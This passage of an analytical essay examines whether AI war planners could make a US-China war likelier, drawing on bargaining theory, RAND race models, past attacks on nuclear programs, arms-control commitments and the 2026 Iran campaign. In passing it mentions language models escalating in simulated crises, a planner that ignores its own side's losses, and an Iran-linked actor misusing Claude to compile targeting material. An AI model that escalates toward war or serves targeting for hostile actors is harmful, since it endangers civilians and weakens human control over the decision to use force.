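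Haste also leaves less time to find a model's faults before anyone relies on it. Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and an official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days. Kane and Chaudhry note that reliability varies enormously by task. On one benchmark, leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but someone still has to find out which questions a new model gets wrong.

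### When both sides use similar models

Rival states may end up relying on similar models. US Central Command used Claude against Iran, and Schuler reports that Anthropic has since disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using Claude to track American naval forces and compile targeting material. Models from different companies can also share mistakes if their training text overlaps heavily. Little direct evidence exists on how far military systems share mistakes, but the bargaining model shows which shared mistakes would be dangerous.

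A shared mistake about relative strength does not make a deal harder to reach. If both planners think A has a 70 percent chance of winning when the true figure is 60, the range of acceptable deals moves to between 0.55 and 0.85 but stays as wide as before. B may concede too much, but there is no war. The danger is much greater when each planner overrates its own side.

A shared mistake about the value of surprise has the opposite effect. Suppose A would win with probability 0.62 if it struck first and 0.58 if B did, so surprise hardly matters. Both planners have learned from military writing that overrates the attacker, and each adds 0.15 to its own side's chance of winning after a surprise attack. A then demands at least 0.62, and B will leave it no more than 0.58. The mistake eliminates a range of mutually acceptable settlements that was 0.26 wide. Neither government could discover the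 mistake by comparing its planner's answer with its rival's, because both planners would agree that striking first is advantageous.

Similar models on opposing sides could also make the same mistake about the other side's intentions. If both tend to classify routine exercises as preparations for war, each side will see the other's precautions as confirmation. Using models from several companies would provide some protection, but only if a different model checks the first one's assessment. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

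### When better analysis prevents a war

AI could also correct false beliefs that people would have acted on. In late February an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. The senators' letter mentions reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographic data. These accounts are compatible, since an AI platform will repeat old mistakes if people don't give it current data. A system that read every note on every target might have prevented the strike on the school.

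Checking is also easier than planning in one respect, because when several weak conditions combine to make war look attractive, refuting any one of them may be enough to restore a settlement. This holds for all four conditions in the table above. Showing that the first-strike advantage was zero instead of 0.10 would reopen the bargaining range even if the other estimates were right. Reviewers could usefully ask the planner which of its estimates, if wrong, would reverse the recommendation, and check those first.

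Greater accuracy also more than offsets the harm of a wider search. In the example of the optimizer's curse, suppose better analysis cuts the typical error from 0.05 to 0.02. The planner could then compare a million plans, and the best would still appear worth slightly less than the 0.60 that A already holds. This is the strongest reason to think AI could make governments less likely to fight by mistake, provided the errors are random and whoever checks the planner's work doesn't make the same ones.

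But some beliefs are much easier to check than others. Officials could test the claim about the Chinese ship by going back to the intelligence on its cargo, but no state can rehearse a disarming strike to find out whether it would work. Better analysis is therefore least able to correct the beliefs that matter most to the decision to attack.

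## How likely these conditions are between AI-armed states

No two states with advanced AI have fought each other, so nobody can calculate the odds from past wars. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of preventive war, attacks on nuclear programs, models of the AI race, official statements and the recent war with Iran. It suggests that a war over AI between the United States and China is unlikely at present, mainly because both have nuclear weapons. The risk could still rise quickly, because it depends heavily on leaders' beliefs about AI, which can change faster than their arsenals.

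### When a preventive attack is likely

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined three scenarios for preventive military action in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025) quotes their four variables in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival would make once it was stronger.

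All four have counterparts in the two-period example: the fall from p1 to p2, the chance that a war would stop B's rise, the cost c, and the share B would leave A tomorrow. War is unlikely partly because all four have to favor it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a government comes to expect a decisive and lasting shift in its rival's favor. If it does, there is a 30 percent chance it thinks an attack would prevent the shift, then a 20 percent chance it finds the cost bearable, and then a 50 percent chance it considers conflict inevitable. The chance of an attack is then 0.9 percent. If the four figures rise to 60, 50, 30 and 70 percent, the chance of an attack rises sevenfold, to 6.3 percent, although none of the four has more than doubled. The figures are invented, but they show how a low risk could grow without any single dramatic change.

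Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Leaders would also have to believe they could attack without starting a general war, which might ruin them as surely as falling behind would.

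Their most surprising finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The two-period example suggests why. A state that fears falling behind might have a 50 percent chance of winning now and 10 percent later. If war reduces its payoff by 0.3, fighting today is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth up to 1, so it should wait. A state that already has the only AGI might have a 90 percent chance now and 50 percent once its rival catches up. Fighting is then worth 1.5 and waiting at most 1.2, so it should attack. The monopolist would also know that the technology works, while the other state could only guess.

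*The Manhattan Trap* focuses mainly on the risk of an attack by the state that is behind, so this finding shifts some of the concern to the leader. The finding applies less to a leader whose rival has a secure second strike. In the example, the monopolist would wait if the war cost were above 0.8, and a nuclear war would far exceed that.

Clark concludes that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. But leaders who knew nothing about it would have no reason to negotiate before a crisis, and might learn of a rival's lead during one. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty could either make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

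### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear programs are the closest historical parallel, because a rival's first bomb also threatens to change the balance of power permanently. The table lists some well-known cases in which states attacked such a program or considered doing so.

| Year | Attacker and target | What happened | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States, China | Considered, not carried out | Not until October 1964 |
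| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Considered, not carried out | Yes, a small number |
| 1981 | Israel, Iraq | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | No |
| 1991 | US-led coalition, Iraq | Bombing during the Gulf War | No |
| 1991 | Iraq, Israel | Missiles fired toward the Dimona reactor in the same war | Yes, undeclared |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea | Considered, not carried out | Uncertain |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria | Israel bombed a reactor under construction | No |
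| 2025 | Israel and the United States, Iran | Bombing of enrichment sites | No |

The only attack in the table on a state with nuclear weapons came from Iraq, which was already at war and losing. Both superpowers considered attacking China and held back. This is fairly good evidence that the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages preventive attack, though the cases are few and governments may have considered other attacks in secret.

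In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study of the years from 1941 to 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the other state was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests were very different. From the US perspective, China clearly meets the second and third conditions. The first applies less strongly, because American and Chinese forces have not fought a war against each other since Korea in the early 1950s.

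The nuclear parallel has limits. A new nuclear power can usually be deterred, which is one reason the United States could live with Soviet and Chinese bombs. A rival with a decisive lead in AI might take away the means of deterrence, and leaders who expected that would have a stronger motive to attack than any government in the table. But the military value of AGI is still a forecast, whereas everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do. Analysts in Washington have begun to discuss strikes on Chinese data centers in public, though such discussion is still far from a decision to strike.

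Sabotage is more likely than bombing. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. A similar attack on an AI project might seem low-risk to the attacker, but it would add to the pressure on the victim to use its capabilities before it loses them.

### Models of a race with one winner

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have also modeled the race itself. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets the larger payoff, while the other gets a smaller one from adopting the technology later. Acceleration improves a country's chance of being first but produces a riskier kind of AGI. Both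 countries have the same information and see the benefits and dangers in the same way.

As a numerical example of such a game, suppose being first is worth 10 and being second 4. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. Let k be the harm each country suffers if the riskier kind of AGI arrives. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

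| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 7 | 5.2 − 0.8k |
| Accelerate | 8.8 − 0.8k | 7 − k |

If k is below 2.25, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When k is 1, both countries accelerate and each gets 6, though each would get 7 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. If k is between 2.25 and 9, each country does best to match its rival, so mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. If k is above 9, a country does better to hold back even if its rival races. Abraham and colleagues also find that countries may still race when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first.

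The result depends heavily on the large gap between the payoffs for first and second place. If being second were worth 8 instead of 4, mutual restraint would become stable once k passed 0.75. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months, so both countries developing AGI at nearly the same time is at least as plausible as a single winner. The assumption that both governments hold identical beliefs is also doubtful, since each may think that it is ahead or that the other underestimates the danger.

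In the RAND model, the two countries can accelerate but cannot go to war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026), comes closer to modeling war. It begins with a single choice in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play probably fails to help because a breakthrough could end the contest before either side could punish the other. Cooperation becomes possible again when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

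In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the present race, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the numerical example, this amounts to claiming that k is already large. The disagreement is therefore more about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much the runner-up would lose than about game theory. A model can be used to work out what follows from a given k, but not to estimate k or the probability of war.

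### Whether a slow or a fast transition is safer

Two contributors to the Perry World House volume disagree about when the danger would be greatest. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of nuclear programs, thinks the main risk lies in a long period before AGI when governments are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and intentions. A faster and more transparent race could shorten this period and give governments a common understanding of the risks. AGI might then help them predict each other's behavior and avoid misunderstandings.

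Miles Brundage blames the speed of the AI race. Companies already cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors, and the consequences become more serious as AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to develop. In 2025 he forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, which would leave governments little time to write careful rules.

Who is right depends on how much speed raises the yearly risk of war and how much it shortens the transition. If a slow transition lasts ten years and carries a 1 percent chance of war each year, the total risk is about 10 percent. A two-year transition with a 5 percent yearly risk has almost the same total. Kreps is right if speed shortens the transition by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

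Bargaining theory gives some support to both Kreps and Brundage. Ambiguity makes it easier for both sides to overrate their chances, while speed produces large, sudden shifts of power that can make promises worthless. But Kreps's remedy requires a race that is both fast and transparent, and a government in a close race has strong reasons to hide its progress. The arrival of AGI would not end the ambiguity either, since rivals would still have to guess what the new system could do in a war. Brundage therefore seems to have the better case about great-power war, though slowing down would not remove the danger Kreps identifies.

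### What leaders in Washington and Beijing believe

Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AGI, whether or not they are right. A RAND exercise supports this. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the usual government procedures through which someone might find a mistake.

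Some American institutions take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins suggests the same belief, but politicians say similar things about trade, and the slogan is weak evidence of a willingness to fight.

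American statements have also become harder to interpret. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed replacing it with "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). A White House document about super intelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI, but a Chinese analyst, or an AI planner reading translated documents, could take it as evidence that Washington is close to something far more powerful.

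Chinese leaders also attach great importance to AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the country's latest five-year plan, which calls for China to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". But technological leadership is a much broader aim than superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build superintelligence. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. That would lower the risk of preventive war for now, but these policymakers might react badly if events suddenly changed their minds.

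Each side may also misread the other's confidence. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was getting ahead. Some Trump administration officials, however, believe the United States leads but could lose its lead. A state that expects its position to improve has little reason to attack, so optimism about the long run in both governments would be reassuring.

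The governments may mean different things even when they use the same words. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, both claimed to have achieved strategic stability. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two official accounts and found that Washington presented the outcome as a package of deals and Beijing as a doctrine.

### Commitments on nuclear control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most specific shared commitment on the subject. It rules out letting a machine alone decide to launch, but it does not cover the systems that warn of an attack and recommend a response. A president could comply with its wording by personally approving a launch that an AI system had flagged as urgent. It also does not cover conventional strikes and cyberattacks, which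 are more likely ways for a war to begin.

Lonergan reports that the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump in Washington in September 2026 affirmed a broader principle, that "AI must be kept under human control". The two governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and Lonergan points out that the new arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. She sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and compares them to those between the United States and the Soviet Union.

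Such measures can be useful even if neither side trusts the other. When the first check on a warning suggests an attack, a phone call about a strange failure in a military network could serve as a second check. It is uncertain whether the new channel would work this way. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the talks had not yet taken place, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In an emergency that lasts only minutes, those details could matter more than the wording of the summit statements.

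Stronger commitments would be hard to verify. In the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets. They propose instead a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. This could help a state tell a rival's war planner from its commercial systems, but it would not help the state learn the planner's objective or how much evidence the planner needed before recommending a strike.

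Rendall and colleagues mention assurances about human control from several states besides the two already discussed, but they doubt that every nuclear power would respect such assurances, especially weaker states that are losing ground.

### What the war with Iran suggests

The 2026 campaign against Iran is the best available test of whether AI-aided planning brings quick victory. Claude and Maven produced about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the campaign lasted 38 days.

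Planning speed does not appear to have determined how long the campaign lasted. American forces made about 13,000 strikes, an average of 340 a day. At the highest rate claimed for it, 5,000 targets a day, the Maven system could have produced 13,000 targets in less than three days, though the comparison is rough because a target can require more than one strike. The limits were probably the supply of aircraft and munitions, the difficulty of finding mobile weapons, and Iran's ability to keep fighting after heavy losses. This fits Weisiger's doubts about what better planning could achieve.

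A supporter of AI planning could reply that the campaign might have taken much longer without it, that attacks on the first day may have prevented many Iranian launches, and that a war can continue for political reasons after one side has won most of the battles. These objections are fair, though nobody can test how the war would have gone without the software. But they support only the claim that AI made American forces more efficient, which is much weaker than the claim that it can deliver a decisive result in days.

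The lesson for a war with China is even more limited. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the United States, so faster planning had an unusually good chance to be decisive. If it could not end that war quickly, a planner should be very doubtful about a quick victory over a great power. But a government that remembers the 1,000 targets in a day more than the five weeks that followed could overestimate the value of striking first, and one that expects to be attacked could become more nervous.

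### Estimates for each condition

Cyberattack is probably the largest source of uncertainty about the conditions other than preventive war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. The paper also considers how AI could change the features that have confined them to tactical uses. If AI removed those limits, the gain from striking first could rise sharply even without new missiles.

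AI could also strengthen the defense. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) advises the US military to use AI to field large numbers of weapons, deceive adversaries, withstand cyberattacks and support mission command, which lets subordinates decide how to carry out an order. Forces built this way would be harder to disable with a single attack.

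The estimates below give the chance that, in a serious crisis between the United States and China, each condition would be strong enough for an AI planner to rate attacking above waiting. "Very unlikely" means less than 5 percent, "unlikely" 5 to 20 percent, and "possible" 20 to 50 percent. The chance of war is lower, because leaders can reject a planner's advice. "Far stronger AI" means systems that outperform people at most military planning and research, with one country perhaps a year or more ahead. All the figures are rough judgments, and those for far stronger AI could easily be wrong by a whole category.

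| Condition | Now | With far stronger AI | Main evidence | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all prize or threat to survival | Very unlikely | Possible | Leaders talk of winning, but nuclear war threatens survival more than losing the AI race does | Signs that a lead brings lasting control, or a reliable way to share the gains |
| Fear of a rival's coming advantage | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Burdette and Demelash find a low risk of war; attacks on nuclear programs have mostly spared nuclear-armed states | A sudden advance that rivals cannot copy |
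| Large gain from striking first | Unlikely | Possible | Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars; Sulmeyer finds that cyber operations have mostly disappointed | A cyberattack that disables a major power's forces for days |
| Disarming nuclear strike | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Submarines are hard to find, and no state can rehearse the attack | Reliable tracking of submarines, or very large missile defenses |
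| Pressure to use AI before losing it | Very unlikely | Possible | The Gulf data centers proved vulnerable, but a state can copy a finished planner | Exercises showing whether forces can fight without their main planner |
| Opponent believed to be irrational | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Several leaders whom others called mad were deterred, and nuclear retaliation raises the strike threshold | Automated retaliation, or a rival's planner with authority to attack |
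| Planner that ignores its own side's losses | Unlikely | Possible | Published scoring rules leave out civilians and settlements | Independent checks of objectives, or more authority for planners |
| Several weak conditions together, or a false belief in one | Unlikely | Possible | The Chinese ship incident, and escalation by language models in some simulated crises | More time for checking, or an incident channel that works under pressure |
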